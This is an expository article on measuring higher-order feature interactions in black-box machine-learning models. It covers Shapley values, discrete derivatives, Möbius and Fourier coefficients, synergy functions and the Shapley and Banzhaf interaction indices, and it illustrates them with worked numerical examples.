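# Measuring higher-order feature interactions in black-box models

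## What does it mean for features to interact in a black-box model?

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output. For example, it may turn a loan application into a probability of default, or a film review into a score for positive sentiment. The pieces of the input, such as the applicant's income or the words of the review, are its features. Two features interact when their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. High debt, for instance, may raise the predicted probability of default slightly for most applicants but sharply for those on a low income. Adding a fixed amount for debt to a fixed amount for income would then not reproduce the model's output. Larger groups of features can interact in the same way.

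Most models of practical interest are black boxes. Enouen and Liu distinguish two senses of this term in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*. A model may be opaque, meaning that nobody can follow its computation even when they can see every parameter, or it may be closed, meaning that outsiders can send it inputs and collect outputs but cannot inspect anything in between. Game-theoretic measures of interaction need only inputs and outputs, so they apply in both cases.

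### From one prediction to a value function

The simplest way to learn what a feature contributed to a model's prediction for one input is to remove the feature and run the model again. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so the experimenter masks the feature by replacing it with a neutral placeholder or some other value. The choice of replacement matters a great deal. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates masking with a sentence from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a sentiment classifier's raw score for the positive class from positive to negative.

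Doing this for every choice of words to keep gives a function on subsets. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $S$ any subset of it. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are kept and the rest are masked, so $v(N)$ is the original prediction and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with everything masked. Game theorists call $S$ a coalition, treating the features as players. Each feature is either kept or masked, so there are $2^n$ coalitions. That is 64 for the six-word sentence, 1,048,576 for a twenty-word sentence, and a 302-digit number for a thousand-word review.

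The value function $v$ is specific to one input, so a different review has a different $v$ even under the same model. It also has to return a single number. For models that write text, Kang and colleagues score how likely the model is to produce its original answer when given the masked prompt. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, show that many explanation methods can be described by three decisions: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the resulting values into scores. The first two decisions determine $v$. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, apply the same scheme with training examples or attention heads, which are components inside a language model, as the players instead of input features.

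### The Shapley value

A table of $2^n$ numbers explains little, so the usual next step is to compress it into one score per feature. Cooperative game theorists had already studied this problem as that of dividing a group's earnings among its members. Their basic quantity is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it, $v(S \cup i) - v(S)$. Gevaert and Saeys describe a three-player game in which one player adds exactly 1 to every coalition, but the coalitions containing that player are worth 4.25 on average. Scoring players by the worth of their coalitions, without the subtraction, would credit this player for what the other two contribute.

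A feature's marginal contribution usually depends on which other features are already there, so some average is necessary. Imagine the features arriving one at a time in random order, each collecting its marginal contribution to those already present. The Shapley value of a feature is the average amount it collects over all $n!$ orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Grouping the orders by the set $S$ that precedes $i$ gives the equivalent formula

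$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup i) - v(S) \right].$$

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of these properties. The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ (efficiency). A feature that makes the same contribution to every coalition receives exactly that contribution as its score (the dummy property). Relabelling the features does not change the score each one receives (symmetry). The scores are linear in $v$, so the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.

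A small invented example with three features will serve from here on. These are its eight values:

| Features kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

With three features there are six orders of arrival. Every row of the next table adds up to 9, the full prediction.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
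|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.83 | 2.83 | 1.33 |

### What single-feature scores leave out

Suppose another model adds 4.83 points when feature 1 is present, 2.83 for feature 2 and 1.33 for feature 3. Its full prediction is also 9, and its Shapley values are the same as those in the running example. But the two models respond differently to masking. With only feature 2 present, the additive model gives 2.83 and the running example gives 0. The Shapley values alone are therefore not enough to tell which model produced them, or whether feature 3 contributes its 1.33 by itself, with one other feature or with both. Grabisch and Roubens, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, made the same criticism of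 values in general, that an average of added worth does not explain why a player's score is large.

The review sentence has the same problem. "Never" and "fails" each sound negative alone, but together they express praise. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the other four words stay in place and the score is 0 with both words masked, −1 with only "never", −1 with only "fails" and +2 with both. Each word adds −1 if it arrives first and +3 if it arrives second, so each has a Shapley value of +1. Kang and colleagues report that methods that score words individually do give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". These scores are correct averages, but they could lead a reader to think that the classifier treats "fails" as a word of praise, when the positive effect comes entirely from the combination.

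A word may also have almost no effect alone but a large effect in combination with other words. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gives the example "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", which a sentiment model classifies as negative. The classification depends on "not", but the value of "not" with every other word masked should be close to zero because the word carries no sentiment of its own.

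Misreadings of this kind can misdirect an investigation. Butler and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem with no moral dilemma, in which "True" was plainly the right answer. The model answered correctly 8% of the time. SHAP, the most widely used Shapley-based method, pointed to the individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly changed the answers. A search for interactions found a joint effect of four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the failure rate fell almost to zero. This is only one prompt, and swapping four words is a bigger edit than swapping one or two, so comparing the result with swaps of other groups of four would strengthen the case. The example does show that replacing a word with a high individual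 score may not fix the error.

### Defining the interaction

For two features the definition takes one line of arithmetic. Starting from the fully masked input, feature 1 alone changes the output by $v(1) - v(\varnothing)$, feature 2 alone by $v(2) - v(\varnothing)$, and both together by $v(12) - v(\varnothing)$. Subtracting the two separate changes from the joint change leaves

$$v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing).$$

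If this quantity is positive, the features contribute more together than separately. If it is negative, they overlap or counteract each other, and if it is zero, their effects add. In the running example it equals 5 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 3. For "never fails", with the invented numbers, it is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4. It also equals the change in one feature's marginal contribution when the other is present. In the running example, feature 1 adds 2 to the empty coalition and 5 when feature 2 is present, a difference of 3.

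The calculation so far masked feature 3. If we keep feature 3 throughout, the interaction between features 1 and 2 changes from 3 to $v(123) - v(13) - v(23) + v(3)$ = 9 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 7. Grabisch and Roubens saw that comparing only $v(12)$ with $v(1) + v(2)$ was too crude for this reason, and that a definition also has to consider what happens when the two players join other coalitions. A pair among $n$ features has $2^{n-2}$ such contexts.

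The discrete derivative keeps track of the context. For a single feature it is the marginal contribution, $\Delta_i v(T) = v(T \cup i) - v(T)$, where $T$ is a set of features already present. Each further feature $i$ brings one more difference:

$$\Delta_{S \cup i} v(T) = \Delta_S v(T \cup i) - \Delta_S v(T).$$

Written out in full, for a context $T$ that contains no member of $S$, this is an alternating sum over all the ways of adding members of $S$ to $T$:

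$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|} \, v(T \cup L).$$

The name comes from calculus, where the mixed partial derivative of a function of two variables is zero if the function is a sum of two functions, one of each variable. The order of the interaction is the number of features in $S$, and "higher-order" usually means three or more.

In the example, the derivative of all three features at the empty context is 7 − 3 = 4, because adding feature 3 raises the interaction of features 1 and 2 from 3 to 7. Starting from any other pair also gives 4. The interaction of features 1 and 3 rises from 0 to 4 when feature 2 is added, and the interaction of features 2 and 3 rises from 0 to 4 when feature 1 is added. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, use this symmetry to justify speaking of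 a simultaneous interaction among three players, because if one player leaves the interaction of the other two unchanged, the same is true of each of the three.

They warn that a derivative of zero for a set means only that its members have no simultaneous interaction in that context. Smaller groups inside the set may still interact strongly. For example, if a model with three features gives one point for each pair present, $v$ is 0 for any single feature, 1 for any pair and 3 for the whole set. The third-order derivative is then 3 − 3 + 0 − 0 = 0, even though every pair interacts.

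### The model, the data and the world

A discrete derivative describes how a model's output changes when features are masked. People often confuse it with correlation between features, which is a property of the data. A model that computes $x_1 + x_2$ has no interaction, however strongly the two features are correlated, and a model that computes $x_1 x_2$ has one even if they are independent.

Correlation can still affect the measured interaction through the masking rule. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and average 0, the model adds them, and the input has both equal to 1. If the experimenter replaces an absent feature with 0, then $v(1) = v(2) = 1$ and $v(12) = 2$, so the interaction is zero. If the experimenter instead infers the absent feature from the remaining one, then $v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 2$ and the interaction is −2. It is negative, even though the model only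 adds, because each feature already determines the other. Enouen and Liu trace much of the argument in the field to this difference between explanations that are true to the model and those that are true to the data.

An interaction in a model need not be a causal interaction in the world. Suppose a hospital model predicts a high risk of death only when a patient's record lists two particular drugs together. The drugs interact in the model, and masking either one lowers the predicted risk. But the combination may be harmless, and the model may predict a high risk because doctors prescribe the pair only to patients who are already gravely ill. Masking is an experiment on the model, so its results support causal claims about the model's output. Causal claims about patients require causal assumptions that interpretability research mostly lacks, as Enouen and Liu stress.

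### Where the measures came from

Statisticians studied interactions before game theorists did. Enouen and Liu begin with Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance in 1925 and John Tukey's work in 1949, which identified non-additivity as the mark of an interaction. Because experiments were expensive, their designers often assumed that interactions of three or more variables were zero. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953. John Harsanyi, in 1959 and again in 1963, assigned every coalition a "dividend", which is its discrete derivative at the empty context (later called the Möbius coefficient). He showed that dividing each dividend equally among the coalition's members gives the Shapley value (Dehez, 2015, *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*). In 1999 Grabisch and Roubens gave interaction indices an axiomatic basis. They believed that nobody in cooperative game theory had considered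 interaction before, and Enouen and Liu still date the study of pairs from their paper, but Fujimoto and colleagues credit Guillermo Owen with an earlier index for pairs. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered that index twenty years later, and Grabisch then extended it to larger sets. Machine learning took up the Shapley value in earnest with Lundberg and Lee's SHAP in 2017. New interaction indices for explaining models followed, including the Shapley-Taylor index in 2020 and Faith-Shap in 2023.

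## How does the Möbius transform give every set of features its own term?

In the running example, the interaction of features 1 and 2 was either 3 or 7, depending on the context. The simplest way to get one number per set is to use the empty context every time, as Harsanyi did with his dividends. Most machine-learning papers now call the result the Möbius coefficient of $S$:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} \, v(T).$$

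For a single feature this is $v(i) - v(\varnothing)$, and for a pair it is the four-term expression from the previous section. The Möbius transform is the operation that turns the $2^n$ values of $v$ into the $2^n$ coefficients. In the running example, $m(1) = 2$, $m(12) = 3$ and

$$m(123) = 9 - 5 - 2 - 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 - 0 = 4.$$

The other five coefficients are zero.

Adding the coefficients of all the subsets of $S$ gives back the model's output:

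$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

For example, $v(12) = 2 + 3 = 5$ and $v(123) = 2 + 3 + 4 = 9$. The general proof substitutes the definition of $m(T)$ and collects the terms that contain a particular $v(L)$. The total weight of $v(L)$ is the sum of $(-1)^{|T|-|L|}$ over all sets $T$ between $L$ and $S$. If $S$ has $r$ features that $L$ lacks, the binomial theorem makes this sum $(1-1)^r$, which is zero unless $r = 0$, so only $v(S)$ remains, with weight 1. The coefficients are also unique, because $v(\varnothing)$ fixes $m(\varnothing)$, each $v(i)$ then fixes $m(i)$, and every larger set adds one equation and one unknown.

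The coefficients show where feature 3 gets its score of 1.33, which the Shapley values alone do not. Dividing each coefficient equally among the members of its set gives scores of 2 + 3/2 + 4/3 = 4.83 for feature 1, 3/2 + 4/3 = 2.83 for feature 2 and 4/3 = 1.33 for feature 3. So feature 3 contributes only in combination with both other features. In the additive model with the same Shapley values, $m(3)$ is 1.33 and every pair and triple has a coefficient of zero.

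A highest-order term is a non-zero coefficient $m(S)$ such that every strict superset of $S$ has coefficient zero. The running example has one, $m(123) = 4$, but a model can have several. The earlier model that gives one point for each pair present has $m(12) = m(13) = m(23) = 1$ and $m(123) = 0$, so all three pair coefficients are highest-order terms.

The coefficients also contain the derivatives in every other context, because

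$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} m(S \cup L).$$

With feature 3 kept, the interaction of features 1 and 2 is $m(12) + m(123) = 7$, as before. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) compares the Möbius coefficient, which keeps no features outside $S$, with the co-Möbius coefficient, which keeps all of them. Interaction indices, covered in the next section, average over the contexts between these two extremes.

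### Unanimity games

The inverse formula has a simple reading in terms of logical ANDs. The unanimity game $u_S$ pays 1 to a coalition that contains all of $S$ and 0 to any other. The running example is then

$$v = 2u_1 + 3u_{12} + 4u_{123}.$$

If $x_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is kept and 0 when it is masked, then $u_S$ is the product of $x_i$ over the features in $S$, and the same function is the polynomial $2x_1 + 3x_1x_2 + 4x_1x_2x_3$. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) describes the unanimity games as a basis for all functions on coalitions, with the Möbius coefficients as coordinates, so every value function is a weighted sum of ANDs, whatever the model.

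*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the weights with a toy classifier that scores an image as a study room using $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$. A book adds 3 points in any scene. A desk, a lamp and a book together add 2 more, and masking any one of them removes those 2 points.

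Trained models have many more terms. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) computed the coefficients for "Her acting never fails to impress" under a version of the language model BERT that classifies film reviews. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, and the pair had a strongly positive one. All the coefficients add up to the full sentence's score of +0.98. Masking "never" removes exactly the coefficients of the sets that contain it, and the score falls to −0.96. Those coefficients therefore add up to +1.94, even though the coefficient for "never" alone is negative.

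### Computing the coefficients

Applying the definition to each set separately takes roughly $3^n$ additions, because a set of size $s$ has $2^s$ subsets. A faster method handles one feature at a time. For feature 1, go through every set that contains it and subtract the entry for the same set without it. Then do the same for feature 2 on the updated table, and so on. These are the passes for the running example:

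| | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of $v$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| After feature 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| After feature 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| After feature 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each pass changes half the table, so the calculation takes $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ subtractions. Kennes and Smets (2013), in *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform*, developed this method for the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, where the same sums convert between two ways of recording degrees of belief. They call the direction that adds up the coefficients the "Möbius transform". By their count, the direct method takes about 3 billion additions for twenty features, and the fast method takes about 10 million. They also show that no algorithm of the same general kind, built from successive rounds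 of addition, needs fewer. If the coefficients are zero for all sets of more than $k$ features, rebuilding $v$ takes only about $k \cdot 2^n$ steps, by a result in *Advances in exact Bayesian structure discovery in Bayesian networks* (2012).

For a black-box model, running the model usually takes longer than the arithmetic, because every value of $v$ in the table requires a run. A computer can do ten million subtractions in a fraction of a second, but a million runs of a large language model take far longer.

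### Continuous inputs

So far each feature has had two states, kept or masked. A model with numerical inputs is a function $f(x)$ of continuous variables, and it would be useful to split the whole function into interactions, not only its values at one input. But there are many ways to write $f$ as a sum of functions that each use some of the variables. For example, $x_1x_2$ can stay as one term or be written as $(x_1 - 1)x_2 + x_2$, which moves part of it into a function of $x_2$ alone.

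Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, remove this freedom with four axioms. They fix a baseline $x'$, and write $x_S$ for the input that agrees with $x$ on the features in $S$ and with $x'$ on the rest. A full-order interaction method gives a score to every set of features, for any choice of $f$, $x$ and $x'$. They require the following:

- Completeness: the scores of all non-empty sets add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
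- Null feature: if $f$ does not vary with $x_i$, every set containing $i$ scores zero.
- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if $S$ scores zero for a function $g$, then $S$ has the same score for $f + g$ as for $f$.
- Baseline test: if $f(x_S)$ stays constant as $x$ varies, $S$ scores zero.

Exactly one method satisfies all four. It gives $S$ the score

$$\phi_S(f)(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(x_T),$$

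which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the synergy function of $S$. At any one input it equals the Möbius coefficient $m(S)$ for the value function $v(T) = f(x_T)$.

The proof works up from small sets. Let $f_S(x) = f(x_S)$, which ignores every feature outside $S$. The difference $f - f_S$ is zero whenever the features outside $S$ are at their baselines, so by the baseline test, the score of $S$ for $f - f_S$ is zero. By the linearity axiom, $S$ then has the same score for $f$ as for $f_S$. By the null-feature axiom, only subsets of $S$ can have nonzero scores for $f_S$, and by completeness those scores add up to $f(x_S) - f(x')$. A single feature must therefore score $f(x_i) - f(x')$, where $x_i$ here is the input with only feature $i$ away from its baseline. A larger set $S$ must score $f(x_S) - f(x')$ minus the sum of the scores of its non-empty strict subsets, which is the same recursion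 that determined the coefficients of $v$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the calculation with

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a + b x_1^2 + c \sin x_2 + d x_1 x_2^2$$

and a baseline of (0, 0). With both features at zero, the output is $a$. Letting only $x_1$ vary gives $a + bx_1^2$, so the synergy of feature 1 is $bx_1^2$. Letting only $x_2$ vary gives $a + c\sin x_2$, so the synergy of feature 2 is $c \sin x_2$. Subtracting all of these from the full function leaves $dx_1x_2^2$ for the pair.

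Each synergy function is a pure interaction, meaning it varies with exactly the features in $S$ and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. A function has only one decomposition into pure interactions. The alternative split of $x_1x_2$ fails because $(x_1 - 1)x_2$ is not zero when $x_1 = 0$.

For smooth functions, the same result follows from a Taylor series around the baseline. Deng and colleagues prove that $m(S)$ is the sum of all the Taylor terms that involve exactly the variables in $S$. The expansion of $c \sin x_2$ has infinitely many powers of $x_2$, and all of them belong to feature 2. An interaction's order is therefore different from polynomial degree in the original inputs. For example, the term $dx_1x_2^2$ is cubic but has order 2.

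### Is the baseline test as modest as it looks?

The baseline test is much more restrictive than Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest when they present it as a modest requirement. A feature at its baseline counts as absent, so if the features in $S$ have no effect when everything else is absent, they do not interact in and of themselves. The table compares three ways of dividing up the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ with a baseline of (0, 0), where $I$ stands for the product $x_1x_2^2$.

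| Method | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy function | $x_1$ | 0 | $I$ |
| Shapley value applied twice | $x_1 + I/4$ | $I/4$ | $I/2$ |
| Synergy function with input and baseline exchanged | $x_1 + I$ | $I$ | $-I$ |

Every row sums to $x_1 + I$. All three methods satisfy completeness, the null-feature axiom and linearity, so only the baseline test distinguishes the synergy function from the other two.

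Rejecting the repeated Shapley value seems right. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses this function to show how such methods mix interactions into single-feature scores. Feature 2 has no effect by itself, but its score includes a quarter of the interaction.

The exchanged version, which is harder to dismiss, starts from the full input and masks features instead of adding them to the baseline, then reverses the sign so that the scores add up to the prediction. Masking feature 2 alone lowers the output by $I$. Masking feature 1 alone lowers it by $x_1 + I$, and so does masking both. The separate losses add up to $I$ more than the joint loss, so the pair scores $-I$. This method gives $S$ a score of zero if the features in $S$ have no effect while everything else is present, which mirrors the baseline test. Someone who wants to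 know which deletions would change a decision might well prefer this condition. The baseline test therefore guards against leakage, but it also commits the user to measuring interactions from an empty input.

The test also assumes that a baseline can represent absence. An income of zero, for example, is a very low income, not a missing one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models have no baseline that represents absence, and that their approach may be unsuitable for those models. The choice of baseline changes the result even in their own example. With a baseline of $(b_1, b_2)$, the synergy of the pair becomes $d(x_1 - b_1)(x_2^2 - b_2^2)$. If $d = 1$ and the input is (1, 2), the pair's synergy is 4 with a baseline of (0, 0) but 3 with a baseline of (0, 1), and the remaining 1 is assigned to feature 1.

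Researchers often average over many replacement values for an absent feature instead of fixing one. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the alternating sum then produces the terms of a functional ANOVA, which splits a function into a constant, single-variable parts, pair parts and so on. These terms depend on the distribution of inputs used, so $m(S)$ is unique only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent.

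### The parity basis

ANDs are not the only possible building blocks. The parity function of a set $S$ is +1 for a coalition that contains an even number of the members of $S$ and −1 for one that contains an odd number. The Fourier coefficient $F(S)$, also called the Walsh–Hadamard coefficient, is the weight of this function in $v$:

$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} F(S) \, (-1)^{|S \cap T|}, \qquad F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} \, v(T).$$

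To convert from Möbius to Fourier coefficients, write $\chi_i = 1 - 2x_i$ for the parity function of one feature. It is +1 if the feature is masked and −1 if it is kept. Then $x_i = (1 - \chi_i)/2$, and the AND of a set $T$ is

$$\prod_{i \in T} x_i = \prod_{i \in T} \frac{1 - \chi_i}{2} = \frac{1}{2^{|T|}} \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|S|} \prod_{i \in S} \chi_i.$$

The last product is the parity function of $S$. Each AND in $v$ that contains $S$ therefore contributes $(-1)^{|S|} m(T)/2^{|T|}$ to the weight of that parity function. Adding up these contributions gives

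$$F(S) = (-1)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|}}.$$

Grabisch and Labreuche derive the same formula by counting coalitions, and give its inverse, $m(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T)$. The two sets of coefficients in the running example are as follows.

| | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m(S)$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
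| $F(S)$ | 2.25 | −2.25 | −1.25 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The model has three non-zero Möbius coefficients and eight non-zero Fourier coefficients. A single AND of $d$ features spreads over $2^d$ parity functions. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for preferring the AND basis when a function consists mainly of conjunctions, in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*. Conversely, a single parity function of $d$ features has $2^d$ non-zero Möbius coefficients, and the coefficient for the full set is $(-2)^d$.

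Unlike ANDs, parity functions are orthogonal, which means the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all coalitions. ANDs overlap; for example, $u_1$ and $u_{12}$ both equal 1 on every coalition that contains features 1 and 2. This overlap amplifies noise in the model's outputs, which is why Kang and colleagues chose the parity basis for their SPEX algorithm.

Orthogonality also means that the squared Fourier coefficients of the non-empty sets add up to the variance of $v$ over random masks, where each feature is kept or masked with equal probability. In the running example, the variance is 9.19, and the triple contributes only 0.25, less than 3%, even though its Möbius coefficient is the largest of all. The coefficient $m(123) = 4$ is the triple's contribution when all three features are present, which happens in only one of the eight coalitions. A term with a large Möbius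 coefficient can therefore have a large effect on the original prediction but little effect on the output for a typical masked input. Grabisch and Labreuche also let features be partly present, at levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and extend $v$ to these levels through its polynomial. The set $S$ then contributes $F(S)^2/3^{|S|}$ to the variance, which reduces the weight of large sets further.

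The Möbius and Fourier bases agree on which sets are highest-order. If every strict superset of $S$ has a Möbius coefficient of zero, the conversion formula reduces to $F(S) = (-1)^{|S|} m(S)/2^{|S|}$, and the Fourier coefficients of those supersets are also zero. The inverse formula gives the converse. But the two coefficients of $S$ differ in size by a factor of $2^{|S|}$, so a highest-order term of twenty features with $m(S) = 1$ has a Fourier coefficient of about one millionth.

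### A simple rule with maximal order

Suppose a spam filter gives a message a score of 1 if it contains any of ten suspicious words and 0 otherwise, and a message contains all ten. Taking the words as the features, $v(S) = 1$ for every non-empty $S$ and $v(\varnothing) = 0$. If $v(\varnothing)$ were also 1, the function would be constant and the alternating sum for any non-empty $S$ would be zero. Changing that one value to 0 removes the term $(-1)^{|S|}$, so

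$$m(S) = (-1)^{|S|+1} \quad \text{for every non-empty } S.$$

All 1,023 non-empty sets of words have a coefficient of +1 or −1. The coefficient of the full set is −1, which has the same magnitude as the coefficient of any single word. Someone who saw only this coefficient might conclude that the filter combines ten words in a complicated way, when any one of them is enough.

The coefficients are still correct. They come from the inclusion–exclusion formula, which for two words is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. Each word adds 1, and the pair subtracts 1 because the filter's output is still 1 when both words are present. With more words, larger sets correct the overcounting or undercounting left by smaller ones. Parity functions do not give a shorter description, since every non-empty set has a Fourier coefficient of $-1/2^n$. For ten words this is −1/1,024, so the top coefficient looks negligible,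 but so do all the others.

Exchanging the kept and masked states does shorten it. The score is 0 only when all ten words are masked, so the rule is an AND of absences, and the exchanged method described above represents it with a single non-zero term. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the terms of that method OR interactions. In their example, a picture of a dog, the nose, tongue and cheek form a snout only if all three are visible, which is an AND. Either of two spotted regions is enough to show a speckled coat, which is an OR.

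The single OR term for the spam filter still has order ten. Exchanging the two states replaces each $x_i$ with $1 - x_i$, which cannot change the degree of the polynomial in the $x_i$. None of these three bases makes the rule low-order, so a high order is weak evidence that a model is doing anything complicated. Ren and colleagues and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) use AND and OR terms together, splitting $v$ into one part for each. Infinitely many splits reproduce the same $v$, so Ren and colleagues fit the one that minimizes the total size of the terms.

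## How do the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices differ?

The Möbius coefficients describe a value function completely, but there are usually too many of them to read. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) explains why a neural network classifies a molecule of 30 atoms as mutagenic. With the atoms as features, there are more than a billion coefficients, of which only 465 belong to single atoms or pairs. Users therefore choose an explanation order $k$, the largest set size that receives a score, and fold the coefficients of larger sets into the scores of smaller ones. Muschalik and colleagues describe the choice of $k$ as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, with the Shapley values at one end ($k = 1$) and the full Möbius transform at the other ($k = n$).

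A summary can be clearer than the full list even when the list is short. The spam filter in the previous section has 1,023 coefficients of +1 or −1. At order 2, the Shapley-Taylor index, defined below, summarises them by giving each word a score of 1 and each pair a score of −0.2. These scores show directly that each word is enough by itself to trigger the filter and that the words' effects overlap.

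The indices differ in how much of a larger set's Möbius coefficient they assign to the smaller sets inside it. If a set of four features has a coefficient of 1, each of the six pairs inside it receives 1/3 under the Shapley interaction index and 1/4 under the Banzhaf interaction index. When the maximum interaction order is two, each pair receives 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor and 3/10 under Faith-Shap.

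### Averaging over contexts

In the running example, the interaction of features 1 and 2 is 3 when feature 3 is masked and 7 when it is kept. An interaction index averages such values. Grabisch and Roubens showed that three properties are enough to fix the general form of the average. Two of them, linearity and symmetry, carry over directly from the Shapley value. The third is the dummy property, which now also requires that a feature making the same contribution to every coalition has no interaction with any other feature. Every index with these properties has the form

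$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} w(|S|, |T|) \, \Delta_S v(T),$$

where the weights depend only on the sizes of the two sets. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, use this common form to estimate all such indices with one algorithm.

The weights are easiest to compare through a random experiment. Each run picks a number $p$ between 0 and 1, keeps each feature outside $S$ with probability $p$, and computes the discrete derivative of $S$ in the resulting context. The score is the average over many runs. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) collects integral formulas equivalent to this experiment for four indices: the Shapley interaction index (SII), the Banzhaf interaction index (BII), the Shapley-Taylor index (STII) and the Faith-Shap index. For pairs at explanation order 2, the four differ only in how $p$ is chosen.

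| Index | Choice of $p$ | Pair's share of a coefficient of size $t$ | $t = 3$ | $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | uniform between 0 and 1 | $1/(t-1)$ | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| BII | always 1/2 | $1/2^{t-2}$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| STII | density $2(1-p)$, mostly small values | $2/(t(t-1))$ | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | density $6p(1-p)$, mostly middle values | $6/(t(t+1))$ | 1/2 | 3/10 |

In the experiment, the coefficient of a set of size $t$ enters the derivative of a pair inside it only when the other $t-2$ features are all present, which happens with probability $p^{t-2}$. The pair's share of that coefficient is therefore the average of $p^{t-2}$. For a four-way term this is the average of $p^2$, which gives the four values in the last column.

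Each pair's share of a three-way term is the average of $p$, the probability that each other feature is present. That average is 1/2 for SII, BII and Faith-Shap, so these indices give each pair the same value in a model with three features. STII differs because it gives more weight to contexts with few features present.

### The two classical indices

SII is Grabisch and Roubens's extension of the Shapley value:

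$$\mathrm{SII}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|! \, (n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!} \, \Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

The Shapley interaction index, like the Shapley value, can be interpreted in terms of random arrivals. If the members of $S$ are merged into one player and all players arrive in random order, the index is the expected derivative of $S$ in the context of the players who arrived before it. In the running example, feature 3 arrives before the merged pair 12 half the time, so the pair scores the average of its two derivatives, (3 + 7)/2 = 5. The pairs 13 and 23 each have derivatives of 0 and 4, so they score 2.

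Many indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy property. Grabisch and Roubens added a recursion axiom, under which the score of a pair is the score of one member when the other is always present, minus its score when the other is always absent. The Shapley value of feature 1 is (5 + 9)/2 = 7 when feature 2 is always present and 2 when feature 2 is always absent, so the pair's score is 5, as before. The same rule gives the scores of triples from those of pairs, and so on, so the scores of single features determine all the others. If the single-feature scores are Shapley values, the resulting index is SII.

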